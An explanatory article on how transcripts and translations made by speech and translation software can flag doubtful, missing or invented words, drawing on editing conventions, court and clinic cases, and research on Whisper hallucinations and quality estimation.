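A separate, linked data file can hold far more than a page can. An older release of TEI shows a sixteenth-century French book in which a single word, "pendans", links to the rectangle of the page image where it appears. In the ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI*, the head of For The Record, which sells recording systems to courts, says its draft transcripts link the written words directly to the audio and video. With such a link, a reviewer could reach the slamming door in the recording with one click.

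A program can also generate the visible flags from the file. EpiDoc, a set of guidelines for encoding ancient texts with TEI, records what the editor did without prescribing the printed sign. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration* shows how one stored entry for a tentative restoration can appear in different house styles, including "Bon[ifatius?]", where the question mark shows the doubt. The weak point is the program that turns the file into a page, because it can drop the flag. EpiDoc's *Damaged characters* shows that the standard stylesheet prints letters tagged as damaged as plain "abc". That does no harm in an inscription, because the letters are still legible, but a clinic's export program that ignored the "inaudible" tag in the same way would print a dose with no sign of doubt.

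A covering note at the front of a document is the natural place for limits that affect all of it, but a poor place to flag a single doubtful word. Law360 Pulse, a legal news service, reported on a defence lawyer who had once spoken too fast in his closing argument while the court's equipment was malfunctioning. The transcript of the argument opened with a disclaimer that much of the recording was unintelligible, so a reader would know that any later sentence might be wrong, but not which ones to doubt.

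The covering note on the transcript of the Lords inquiry includes a warning that "neither Members nor witnesses have had the opportunity to correct the record". It also includes a request that anyone who uses the transcript publicly make that clear, presumably because people who see a quotation elsewhere won't see the note. In the transcript, the Chair thanks "Dr Howard" at the end of the session. No witness had that name, and she evidently meant Dr Haworth. Readers can't tell from the transcript alone whether she misspoke or the transcriber misheard.

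These places work best together. The data file can hold the full entry, and the drafting software can show it to the doctor as a comment. Any doubt that remains can go into the signed sentence in plain words, so that readers still see it if the data file is lost.

### Signing, copying and a second AI

A flag is at risk of being deleted when a draft is signed, because the signer must now stand behind what it says. California officers must vouch for the facts in an AI-drafted report. *Preparation Of Transcript By Court Reporter*, in the Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure, requires the reporter to certify on the last page that the transcript is correct. Someone who signs such a declaration may feel that a bracketed doubt contradicts it and delete the doubt. But "dose inaudible" is a true statement about the recording, so the signer can vouch for it too. Software can help by asking the signer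 what to do with each open flag. If it instead clears all the highlighting when a doctor clicks "sign", the record won't show whether she checked the dose or forgot to.

Copying then repeats whatever the signed note contains. Suppose the doctor signs "amlodipine 5 mg", the next clinician pastes the medication list into a new note, and a referral letter takes the dose from there. A hospital doctor now has three documents that appear to confirm one another, but all repeat one guess, made because a slamming door drowned out the dose. If the first note had read "dose inaudible at 04:12", each copy would at least have given its reader a reason to ask the patient or look at the packet.

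More of the flagging is lost if a second AI summarises the file. It works from the text it is given, so it normally won't receive the highlighting or the linked file. It can also drop doubts that are in the text. Du, Lu and Qu found that models often drop the "possible" from "possible pneumonia", so a model may well drop "partly audible" too. Their test covered doubts that clinicians had expressed, and explicit bracketed flags may fare differently. A developer could easily check by planting flags in a set of notes, having the second system summarise them, and counting the facts that appear in the summaries without their flags. Until then, it is safer to pass along the entries from the data file with the text and have a program check that any summary mentioning the amlodipine dose still includes its flag.

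### Keeping the draft and the recording

An older version of a report may still contain a flag that was deleted from the final one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has accused the makers of police-report software of deliberately obscuring which parts of a finished report the AI wrote. California Penal Code section 13663 requires police to keep the first draft, which would show those parts. It would also show a deleted flag, provided the flag was in the draft itself. Highlighting that existed only on the officer's screen might not count as part of the "initial document or narrative" that police must keep.

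The law has other limits. The AI disclosure can go on each page or in the body of the text, so an agency could apparently print it only once, and a photocopied page might not show it. The draft does not count as the officer's statement. The most important limit is that the section sets no period for keeping the footage that the agency's audit trail must identify. If the agency deletes the footage before it deletes the report, as other rules may allow, the audit trail will point to a file that no longer exists.

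Indiana requires the court reporter to keep the transcript in its original word-processing format as well as the PDF that goes to the court. The word-processing copy may preserve comments that the PDF lacks. But it needn't be a first draft, and a reporter who corrects a machine transcript in place overwrites what the software produced.

Keeping a draft is a poor substitute for keeping the source. The draft can show that the AI wrote "5 mg" and the doctor let it stand, but only the recording can show that the door slammed. The ABA Journal describes *Cleveland v. McGervey*, in which an Ohio trial court switched on its audio system only when the prosecution began cross-examination. Because part of the trial was unrecorded, the appeal court couldn't review the case properly and ordered a new trial.

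NHS clinics, which may delete the recording after signing, could keep a few seconds of audio around each unresolved flag. A clip of a doctor naming a drug is still personal data, but it contains far less than a recording of the whole consultation. If a clinic deletes all the audio, the software should change the flag from "check 04:12" to "inaudible; recording deleted" so that nobody looks for the deleted file.

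### What each flag should contain

The conventions above, taken together, suggest five items for each entry in the data file. The muffled dose and the doctor's reply about the diuretic would look like this:

| Item | Muffled dose | Reply about the diuretic |
|---|---|---|
| Span | The number of milligrams after "amlodipine" | "Mejor lo dejamos" and its translation |
| Kind of uncertainty | Input loss: door slam | Model doubt: translation |
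| Alternatives | None audible | Drop the diuretic; leave the patient on it |
| Link to the source | Recording, 04:12 | Recording, 06:30 |
| Resolution | Doctor recalls 5 mg; recording still inaudible | Spanish speaker confirms: dropped |

The flag should cover only the uncertain words. If it covers the whole amlodipine sentence, the next reader may also distrust "once daily", which was clear. The flag should also state the kind of uncertainty, so the reviewer can judge whether replaying the audio is worth her time.

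The alternatives should come from the source. If someone heard a syllable that could be "cinco" or "quince", the entry should list both 5 and 15. It shouldn't list 5 and 10 just because doctors often prescribe those doses. Even an empty list shows that any number in the note came from somewhere other than the recording.

Whether a reviewer can check a flag by following its link to the audio depends partly on their playback equipment. James Tompkinson, a linguist at the University of York, warned the Public Services Committee that jurors may fail to hear words that a transcriber heard on good headphones, because the courtroom's playback is worse. Similarly, a reviewer who replays 04:12 on a laptop in a busy corridor may wrongly confirm that the dose is inaudible. An entry could therefore record how the reviewer listened, at least where much depends on the answer.

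Recording how a flag was resolved needs the most care, because "resolved" by itself could mean that the doctor replayed the audio, remembered the dose, looked at the prescription or clicked a box to clear the screen. TEI lets an editor attach a name and a level of certainty to a supplied reading, and a clinic should likewise record who settled the point, when and on what evidence. The signed note could then read "Amlodipine 5 mg once daily (dose from the doctor's memory; recording inaudible)". If the doctor had checked the prescription instead, the note could just say "5 mg", and the details of the check could stay in the file.

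The list deliberately omits percentages. TEI encodes an editor's "medium" confidence in one correction to Chaucer as 0.7 and treats the two as the same information. That may be harmless among editors, but a doctor who sees "70%" will reasonably take it for a measured rate. Software can use a calibrated score to decide which items to flag without printing the score in the note. Dow rejected finer grades of doubt on similar grounds. Some scholars wanted an extra sign for letters that survived only as a trace, and he objected that no editor could define where a trace ended and a fair amount began.

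### The cost of marking too much

The 285-page transcript of a 2019 administrative hearing in Maryland, obtained by Law360 Pulse, contained 108 "inaudibles", or about one every 2.6 pages. Planet Depos, the company that produced the transcript, blamed the setting. It said nobody can control the quality and volume of the audio at a public hearing, where people talk over each other and unidentified speakers are scattered across a large room.

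All 108 flags may have been justified, but a lawyer can't tell from them which gaps matter, because a lost "good morning" and a lost answer to the main question are marked with the same word. Replaying every gap at thirty seconds each would take 54 minutes. Trying seriously to recover the words would take far longer, since experts need 60 to 100 times the length of indistinct audio to transcribe it, according to Rhodes's estimate in Harrington's evidence. If each gap lasted five seconds, that would mean between 9 and 15 hours of work for nine minutes of sound.

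A company could bring the number of "inaudible" tags down to zero by letting its software guess, but the transcript would be much less reliable, even if it were easier to read. A better way to reduce the number is to follow Indiana's rule and make every effort to make out the words before writing "inaudible". Dow similarly advises against dotting a chipped letter that can only be an alpha, because if every imperfect letter had a dot, readers could no longer tell which letters were uncertain and which were only damaged. For a scribe, that means leaving a word unmarked when it is clearly audible over background noise, however poor the recording is overall.

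When many gaps remain, they often share a cause. In TEI, an editor gives every stretch of a manuscript damaged by the same water stain the same group number. A transcript could group the gaps caused by a distant microphone in the same way. One entry would explain that the people at the back of the room were too far away and list the affected passages, starting with those where a question has no audible answer. Each gap would still be marked "[inaudible]" in the text, because anyone who quotes that line will probably leave out the explanation.

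## When should a transcript say that the words could not be made out?

A typist who realizes she can't make out a word types "[inaudible]". Speech recognition software usually has no step for detecting and marking unintelligible words, so it writes the most probable text for whatever sound it receives, even one that isn't speech, such as a slamming door.

### How a recogniser scores its words

Outside researchers have studied this fault most closely in Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper processes sound 30 seconds at a time. Its encoder turns the sound into a series of numerical descriptions, and its decoder writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the simplest setting, it writes the most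 probable token, then uses everything written so far to score the next one. It stops when the most probable token is a special one meaning "end of transcript".

To score a whole word, the software combines the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose "amlodipine" comes out as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98. Multiplying them gives 0.58 and taking the lowest gives 0.60, but averaging them (on a log scale) gives 0.83, which hides the second token's low probability. In their work on *Pisets*, a system for transcribing Russian lectures and interviews, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) found that multiplying and taking the lowest worked about equally well, and both worked better than averaging.

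All these probabilities depend on the preceding words as well as the sound. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) used 700 synthetic sentences in which an unexpected word resembled an expected one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them, and Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a much larger language model, did so in 251.

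Silence is the extreme case, because the decoder has no speech to transcribe and relies on the language patterns it has learned. It can output nothing only if the end token scores higher than every word at the first step. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that, on 42 clips of room noise, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 and at least a full stop for all 42.

A recogniser that loses track of the audio doesn't always write a fluent sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two recognisers of other designs. Removing the last stage of the encoder ruined the transcripts, but none of the 354 outputs they sampled across their experiments was fluent, invented text. The ruined transcripts were mostly garble or repeated words, which a reviewer would notice at once.

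### The missing word has no score

Suppose a patient says "I have no chest pain" and the recogniser writes "I have chest pain". Every word in the transcript may be correct and have a high confidence score. Highlighting low-scoring words can't reveal the missing "no", or any other omission, because an omitted word has no score.

Ragni, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) that standard confidence scores take no account of deletions (missed words). *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence* (2021) explains that the average score estimates how many of the written words are right, so a passage can have a high average and still be missing many words. Bondarenko and colleagues left missed words out of their test of doubtful-word flags for the same reason. They noted that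 a recogniser could do well on such a test by writing only the words it was surest of.

A separate detector can check the audio for words that the transcript left out. The one in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) had an average recall of 44.67%, rising to 63.37% in the test condition designed around missing words. Even a correct detection may not show exactly where the word belongs. In an example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a speaker says "that" twice but the transcript has it only once, and either could be the missing one. A flag for a dropped word should therefore cover the short stretch around the gap.

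### Text that nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024), the best-known study of invented text, is now mostly out of date. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice and looked for added text that changed between the runs. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This was probably an undercount, because the search missed inventions that were the same in both runs. Of the 312 transcripts affected, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or a false health condition. Whisper added "at least one worker who sustained critical shock" to a sentence about a rescuer arriving.

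Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Non-speech made up 41% of their recordings, compared with 15% in the control group. Whisper added invented text to 1.7% of their transcripts and 1.2% of the control group's. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues retried the 187 recordings that had led to invented text, and only 12 still did. They found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen the recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other companies' products.

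Later work found the same fault in other recognisers. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people annotate the output of seven recognisers, three of them from Nvidia, on 3,611 clips of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, at rates ranging from 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. Those rates are far above normal because the researchers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer systems wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

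The phrases that Barański and colleagues found speech recognisers inventing were usually short. Ten stock phrases made up 55% of a typical recogniser's inventions. Every recogniser invented "okay" and "yeah", and all but one invented "yes". In a record, these may be worse than a stray sentence about a wounded worker. If a doctor asks whether the patient agrees to an operation and the patient says nothing, a reader can't tell an invented "yeah" from real consent. Deleting stock phrases afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it would also delete real consent.

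Retraining has a similar problem. Mesolitica, a Malaysian group, trained a version of Whisper further on a mix that included non-speech audio. In Zolkepli's tests, the retrained model wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of common phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original model, so it had learned to write less in general. To fix this, Zolkepli trained on both clips in which a voice says "thank you for watching" and clips of the music or noise that tends to trigger the phrase, with an empty transcript for the latter. The best model wrote words on one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%.

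### A signal that ordinary decoding doesn't use

Whisper's internals contain much of the information needed to leave those pages blank. For *The Null Token Knows* (August 2026), Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues collected 630 clips of silence, noise and instrumental music and 430 clips of speech, some clean and some degraded. They recorded the decoder's internal state just before it wrote its first word, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In all six sizes of Whisper, the classifier separated them almost perfectly from the first processing layer onward, with an AUROC of 1.00. Some of that accuracy may reflect differences between the collections the clips came from, because clips from the same collection could appear in both the training and test data.

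The end token, which is the "null token" of the title, also tended to score higher on non-speech, though less reliably (AUROC 0.835 in Whisper-small). Ordinary decoding makes little use of this difference because it only looks for the highest-scoring token. If the end token rises from a very low score to a fairly low one, some word still scores higher and the decoder starts a sentence.

The obvious fix is to add a constant to the end token's logit. Adding 5 makes stopping about 148 times as probable relative to any given word (e⁵ ≈ 148). Borodin and colleagues also tried two stronger edits, which change how the end token's score responds to the decoder's internal state. Finally, they tried gates, which decide whether a clip contains speech before anyone uses the transcript. The results for Whisper-small were:

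| Method | Non-speech clips that produced text | Speech clips left blank or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Fixed bias of 5 toward stopping | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Trained edit to the end token | 0.2% | 67.7% |
| Calculated edit to the end token | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Gate: Whisper's own no-speech score | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| Gate: separate speech detector | 1.3% | at most 10% |
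| Gate: classifier on internal states | 0.0% | at most 10% |

The gates did better than any edit that suppressed a similar amount of text. On clean read speech, the trained edit left the word error rate (the standard measure of wrong, missing and added words) unchanged at 5.11%. But it blanked two-thirds of the harder recordings, which a developer who tested only on clean ones would have missed.

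The figures in the table all come from clips that the researchers used to develop their methods, so they probably make the methods look better than they are. After fixing every setting, the team ran a second test on 600 clips from other recordings. The trained edit cut the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 91.7% to 3.3%, but it also blanked 8.0% of clean speech, 42.7% of noisy speech and 38.7% of accented speech. The team didn't run the gates on these clips, so the gates' advantage remains unconfirmed.

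Borodin and colleagues used the second test to weigh the two kinds of error with a penalty of F + κD, where F is the number of invented words per minute of non-speech, D is the number of deleted words per minute of speech, and κ is how many times as bad a deleted word is as an invented one. The penalty is 32.5 + 1.6κ for the default settings and 10.1 + 17.6κ for the fixed bias. The two are equal when κ is about 1.4, so Whisper's default settings are better than the fixed bias for anyone who thinks a deleted word is one and a half times as bad as an invented one.

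That calculation assumes that the reviewer can't see where speech was left out. If the gate instead prints "[possible speech, not transcribed, 04:12]", the reviewer can recover a lost sentence with a few seconds of listening. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) describes an edit to the decoder that cut the average rate of text on non-speech from 31.31% to 3.74%, but rejected between 0.41% and 9.97% of real speech, depending on the model and test set. The paper similarly suggests keeping the uncertain segments and flagging them for another attempt or for human review.

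Flags matter even with a good speech detector. On long recordings with pauses, Borodin and colleagues found that extracting the speech and transcribing each piece separately reduced invented words in the gaps from 62.0 to 4.7 per minute, and also reduced other errors. But *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November study of dictation software, found that the software lost 23.4% of whispered clips when it received only segments with detected speech, compared with 7.7% when it received everything. Such a detector could leave out what a patient says when she lowers her voice to mention something embarrassing.

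A recogniser can also be accurate while rarely inventing text. Of the 15 models that Borodin and colleagues compared, one called Conformer-RNN-T wrote text on only 1.9% of non-speech clips and had about half Whisper-small's word error rate on clean English. Its design lets it output "nothing here" for each moment of sound, whereas Whisper must either output another word or stop altogether. These figures don't cover words invented in the middle of real speech, which the study left out because there was no clean way to detect them.

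### Answers that the recording doesn't contain

Some newer systems skip the transcript and answer questions directly from sound. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such a system abstains when a recording doesn't contain the answer. The study compared Qwen2-Audio with a two-step pipeline, in which Whisper wrote a transcript and a text model answered from it. The instructions allowed both systems to decline to answer.

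With computer-generated voices, the pipeline made up answers to only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions. Qwen2-Audio did so for 17.5%, and it also refused 61.7% of the questions it should have answered. On 376 questions about passages read aloud by 40 people, the pipeline made up answers to 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 69.8%.

To find out why, they put the same 214 questions to both systems, using a synthetic and a human reading of each passage. The pipeline's rate rose from 11.1% with the synthetic voice to 65.9% with the human one, while Qwen2-Audio's barely changed. Since the recordings had the same content, the problem came from the transcript. For instance, Whisper had transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario", and the second model could not tell from the text that the name was doubtful. A vendor who tests abstention on synthetic speech could therefore get a very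 misleading result.

Asking the same question repeatedly didn't help detect failures. Qwen2-Audio gave the same verdict in all ten attempts on 92% of the unanswerable questions, so variation between its answers predicted its failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.506). A classifier applied to the model's internal state before it began to answer reached 0.773, but that figure rests on only 25 unanswerable questions that the model handled well. Both systems were also fairly small, and the study concerns missing facts rather than muffled words. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a transcript as confirmed because repeated runs produce the same text, even though Koenecke and colleagues caught text that Whisper had invented in 2023 by looking for passages that changed between runs.

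### Three ways to find doubtful words

Bondarenko and colleagues compared three methods on seven Russian lecture recordings, each 20 to 40 minutes long. The first flags words with low token probabilities. The second flags differences between Whisper's text and that of another recogniser, Wav2Vec2. The third stretches the audio by a third, which also changes the pitch, then runs Whisper again and flags any words that changed.

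Neither kind of disagreement reliably beat the token probabilities. The system caught 35% of the wrong words by flagging about 5% of all words. In a 1,000-word transcript with 60 wrong words, it would flag 50 words, 21 of them wrong, and miss the other 39 errors. The flags would help a reviewer with little time, but the unflagged text would still be unsafe to rely on.

Probabilities are much worse at detecting invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Whisper's three built-in warning signs: the average token probability, a measure of repetition and the no-speech score. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 23.6%, compared with 65.5% for a detector that read the decoder's internal states. The internal-state detector, one based on text features and one based on a language model all missed the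 same 12% of the inventions, almost all of them single small words such as "was" and "the".

A second recogniser supplies an alternative reading and may have written a word that the first one dropped, two advantages that the lecture test didn't measure. If one transcript has "no chest pain" and the other has "chest pain", the software can flag the possible omission even though the missing word has no score. The two recognisers should have different designs. Barański and colleagues found that three versions of Whisper invented very similar phrases, so agreement between versions is weak evidence that a phrase was spoken.

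It is probably best to use token probabilities to catch misheard words, a different recogniser to catch dropped ones and a speech detector to catch invented ones. Developers with access to the model's internals can also add a classifier that uses them.

### Guess, alternatives or "inaudible"

Whether the software should write its best guess at a doubtful word or leave a gap depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm each option could do. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, *H* the harm if someone acts on a wrong word, and *G* the harm of leaving a gap. The average harm from a guess is (1 − *p*)*H*, so a guess is better than a gap only when *p* is greater than 1 − *G*/*H*. If a wrong word is twice as bad as a gap, the guess needs to be more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong dose is fifty times as bad as a gap, the guess needs to be more than 98% likely.

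Flagging an uncertain word lowers the harm from an error (*H*) because some readers will check it. But the flag may be lost when the text is copied, so the software should require only slightly less confidence to write down a flagged dose than an unflagged one. *RAS* (2026) proposes a way to score transcripts that leave uncertain segments blank, and uses human listening tests to set a weight similar to *H*. A general benchmark can use one weight for all words, but a clinic needs a higher weight for doses.

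The value of *p* must come from the sound, for the reason that editors of inscriptions judge each letter alone. Software can approximate this with a second recogniser that relies less on context. The rule is then:

| What the sound supports | What the transcript shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No speech | Nothing | A pause after a question |
| One reading, likely enough for its importance | Best guess with a flag | "It started on Tuesday [partly audible, 01:20]" |
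| Two or three readings | All of them | "5 or 15 mg [cinco or quince, 04:12]" |
| Speech, but no usable reading | "Inaudible", with the cause if known | "[dose inaudible, door slam, 04:12]" |

When the speech detector and the recogniser give conflicting results about whether anyone spoke, the transcript should note the conflict and give the time. Someone may have whispered the words, so deleting them could lose real speech, but leaving them unmarked could record consent that nobody gave.

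A transcript should also distinguish "inaudible" from "unintelligible". The transcription guidelines in *VAANI* (2026), a project that records India's languages, use "unintelligible" when the speaker's manner of speech makes a word hard to make out and "inaudible" when the recording does. This helps a reviewer decide what to do next, because another listener who knows the accent may understand an unintelligible word, but she will probably have to ask the speaker about an inaudible one. The project rejects any segment in which more than a quarter of the words carry these marks. A clinic can't discard part of a consultation, but when that many words in a sentence are marked, it could put one flag on the whole sentence, since the few remaining words may give a false idea of the rest.

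### Names, numbers, negations and speakers

These four need stricter treatment because a wrong version usually reads as well as the right one.

An error in an unfamiliar name is safest when it looks odd. In the recordings that Nesterenko and colleagues used, Whisper transcribed "Khanbaliq", an old name for Beijing, as "Can Balik". Readers would query that, but they would not notice "Ontario" in place of "Monterey". If no name clearly fits the audio, the transcript should spell out roughly what was heard and mark the spelling as approximate. Software can also check a half-heard drug name against the patient's medication list, but the flag should then show that the name came from the list.

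A transcript should include a number only if the sound supports it or if it is listed as one of the alternatives, even when the number is the usual dose. Published tests may understate how often recognisers invent numbers. Borodin and colleagues removed digits before counting invented text, so they would have counted a recogniser as silent if it wrote only "5" over a slamming door.

"No", "not" and "never" are short and easy to drop, and an error in one can reverse a diagnosis, as happened to the patient with "null demyelination". A best guess is therefore rarely good enough. If two speech recognisers disagree about a negation, the software should flag the whole clause and link to the audio, even when every written word has a high confidence score.

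**Speaker labels.** Word scores measure only what was said, so the speaker label needs its own score. Every word of a closing argument could be right and still appear under the judge's name, as in the Indiana transcript. The tests above provide little evidence about this problem, and Barański and colleagues excluded clips in which people talked over each other, where labels are hardest to assign. When the speaker is in doubt, the whole turn needs a flag, such as "doctor or patient". In the clinic visit, "entonces mejor lo dejamos" is a medical decision if the doctor said it and a refusal of treatment if the patient did.

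## How should a translation show ambiguity and doubtful wording?

Translating even a perfect transcript of the clinic visit can cause two problems. The Spanish may leave open something that the English has to specify, or the AI may mistranslate clear Spanish. These problems look the same in the translation but need different remedies.

### Unclear in Spanish, or wrong in translation

A patient might say of her family, "Mi madre vive con mi tía. Tuvo un infarto a los cincuenta." Spanish usually drops the subject pronoun, so "tuvo" can mean "he had", "she had" or "it had". English needs a pronoun, but "She had a heart attack at fifty" could refer to either the mother or the aunt, so the translation keeps the ambiguity. If the mother lived with an uncle ("mi tío") instead, the translator would have to choose between "she" and "he". Either sentence would read fluently but would settle a question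 that the patient left open.

After the visit, the clinic sends the patient written instructions in Spanish. The doctor wrote in English to take amlodipine "once daily", and the software translates this as "Tome amlodipino once al día". In Spanish, "once" means eleven. The English was clear, so a Spanish speaker would correct the phrase to "una vez al día" without asking the doctor. If the clinic printed both versions, the patient would have to choose between one tablet and eleven.

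The right response depends on the kind of doubt:

| What the reviewer finds | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three readings that fit in a few words | Give them all | "The patient's mother or uncle had a heart attack at 50" |
| A word with no close English equivalent | Keep the original and add a translator's note | "She suffers from 'nervios' [anxiety, or distress more generally]" |
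| Readings that could change the treatment, and a speaker who is still reachable | Ask, then record the answer | "Who had the heart attack, your mother or your uncle?" |
| A clear source and a doubtful translation | Hold the sentence back until a translator has checked it | "Once al día" |

A translation should put alternative readings next to the words they concern. If it wrote out a full version for each combination of readings, a paragraph with three two-way ambiguities would need eight versions, and few readers would compare them all.

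A word with several dictionary meanings isn't ambiguous if the context settles which one applies. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) gives the example of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that translated a chick's "down" as "plumilla", a pen nib, instead of "plumón", soft feathers. Offering the reader "feathers or pen nib" would have presented the model's mistake as ambiguity in the original.

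### Predicting errors without a correct translation

The clinic has no correct translation to compare the software's output with, but quality estimation predicts translation errors from the source and the translation alone. Its simplest form gives each sentence one score. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), a check of machine-translated test questions, combined such a score with language models that marked the faulty words and rated how serious each fault was. Both methods identified the same weak sets of questions, but only the marked words showed what had gone wrong.

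xCOMET, a widely used quality estimator, learned to mark such error spans from translations in which people had marked the errors by hand. It reads the source and the translation together and outputs the words it predicts to be wrong, each span with a confidence score and a severity of minor, major or critical. Another approach needs no marked examples. The software runs the translation model ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and highlights the words whose probability varies most between runs. Developers can also give a general language model a list of error types and ask it to copy out the faulty words.

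*Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that lengthening such a list helped a model find more errors but also produced more false alarms. The paper's system first judges whether a translation looks correct, and uses the longer lists only for difficult cases. On a standard set of Chinese-to-English translations, it found close to 70% of the wrong words, and its F1 score of 33.8% was the best of the systems compared. Those two figures imply that about 22% of the words it marked were wrong. In a text with 50 wrong words, such a detector would mark about 160 words, of which about 35 would be real errors.

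Some of the false alarms may be matters of opinion, because a sentence can have several good translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026) measured how well annotators agree on which words are wrong. The overlap between the words two people marked reached an F1 of at most 0.51, and the overlap between people and four language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.44. People hardly agreed on "source errors", which are faults in the original text (0.11), and none of the models matched a person on them even once (0.00). Source errors are not quite the same as ambiguities, but the result gives little reason to trust these models to tell an unclear source from a wrong translation. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not the strongest available by then, so newer ones may do better.

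A detector's precision also depends on how bad the translations are. Bao and Carpuat had GPT-5.2 look for mistakes in the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote out before translating from English. Bilingual annotators checked the flags on 30 sentences per language and confirmed 93.1% of the 189 flags for Urdu but only 50.0% of the 58 for Spanish. The Urdu translations were far worse, with major errors in 28 of 30, compared with 5 of 30 for Spanish. A clinic with good Spanish software can therefore expect many false alarms. Flags on the reasoning also don't reliably predict errors in the final translation, since the annotators saw only 41.1% of the real Urdu reasoning errors reflected there.

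### Readers who can't check the translation

Most people who read a machine translation can't read the original. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read four of her messages, each with an English translation, and chose which of two photographs matched each one. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed writing on a floor, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall.

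Visitors who spoke Spanish well noticed the errors. Those who spoke some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and those who spoke none noticed neither. Only 63 visitors spoke no Spanish, and the researchers divided them among three types of error, so the study could have missed a modest ability in this group to spot bad English. Misleading translations led people with little or no Spanish to the wrong photograph more often. Many of those who spoke no Spanish relied on a translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they believed it was right.

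Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested whether feedback helps such readers. They recruited 73 people in the United States who spoke fluent English and little Spanish, and asked them to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer, first without help and then with one of four randomly assigned kinds of feedback. The researchers drew the translations from a collection with planted errors, choosing ten that five bilingual annotators had judged safe and ten they had judged unsafe.

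One group saw xCOMET's highlights on the Spanish text, coloured by severity. Another read a short assessment by the language model Llama-3 70B. A third saw a back-translation of the Spanish into English by Google Translate. The last group got a table of questions that a model had written about the English original. For each question, the table showed one answer from the original and one from the back-translation, in orange if they matched and blue if they differed. For the amlodipine instruction, one question might be how often to take the tablets, with the answers "once a day" and "eleven a day".

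| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Mental burden (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 4.94 |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.00 |

Every type of feedback except the highlights significantly improved on the decisions people had made alone. The question-and-answer table did better than both the highlights and the explanations, but its lead over back-translation was small enough to be due to chance. Explanations led people to abandon right answers more often than any other feedback did. The highlights marked words in a language the participants couldn't read, which would explain their poor result.

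Participants generally judged good translations more accurately than bad ones, but spotting the bad ones matters more when a bad translation could hurt someone. Ki and colleagues also tested only one language pair, and they used planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the errors translation software makes on its own.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

Doctors face the same problem when they send patients home with instructions in a language the doctors don't know. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions with Google Translate's Chinese versions, decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, and rated their confidence. After doing this without help, 35 of them repeated the task with a back-translation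 and 30 with a quality estimate, a label stating that the translation kept the meaning, most of it or only some of it. Three bilingual physicians had judged how accurate and how dangerous each translation was.

The main score added a physician's confidence for each right decision and subtracted it for each wrong one. Quality estimates raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could be chance. But the physicians with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous sentences, as this selection shows:

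| Instruction | Risk from the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of two antibiotics, doxycycline and Keflex | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
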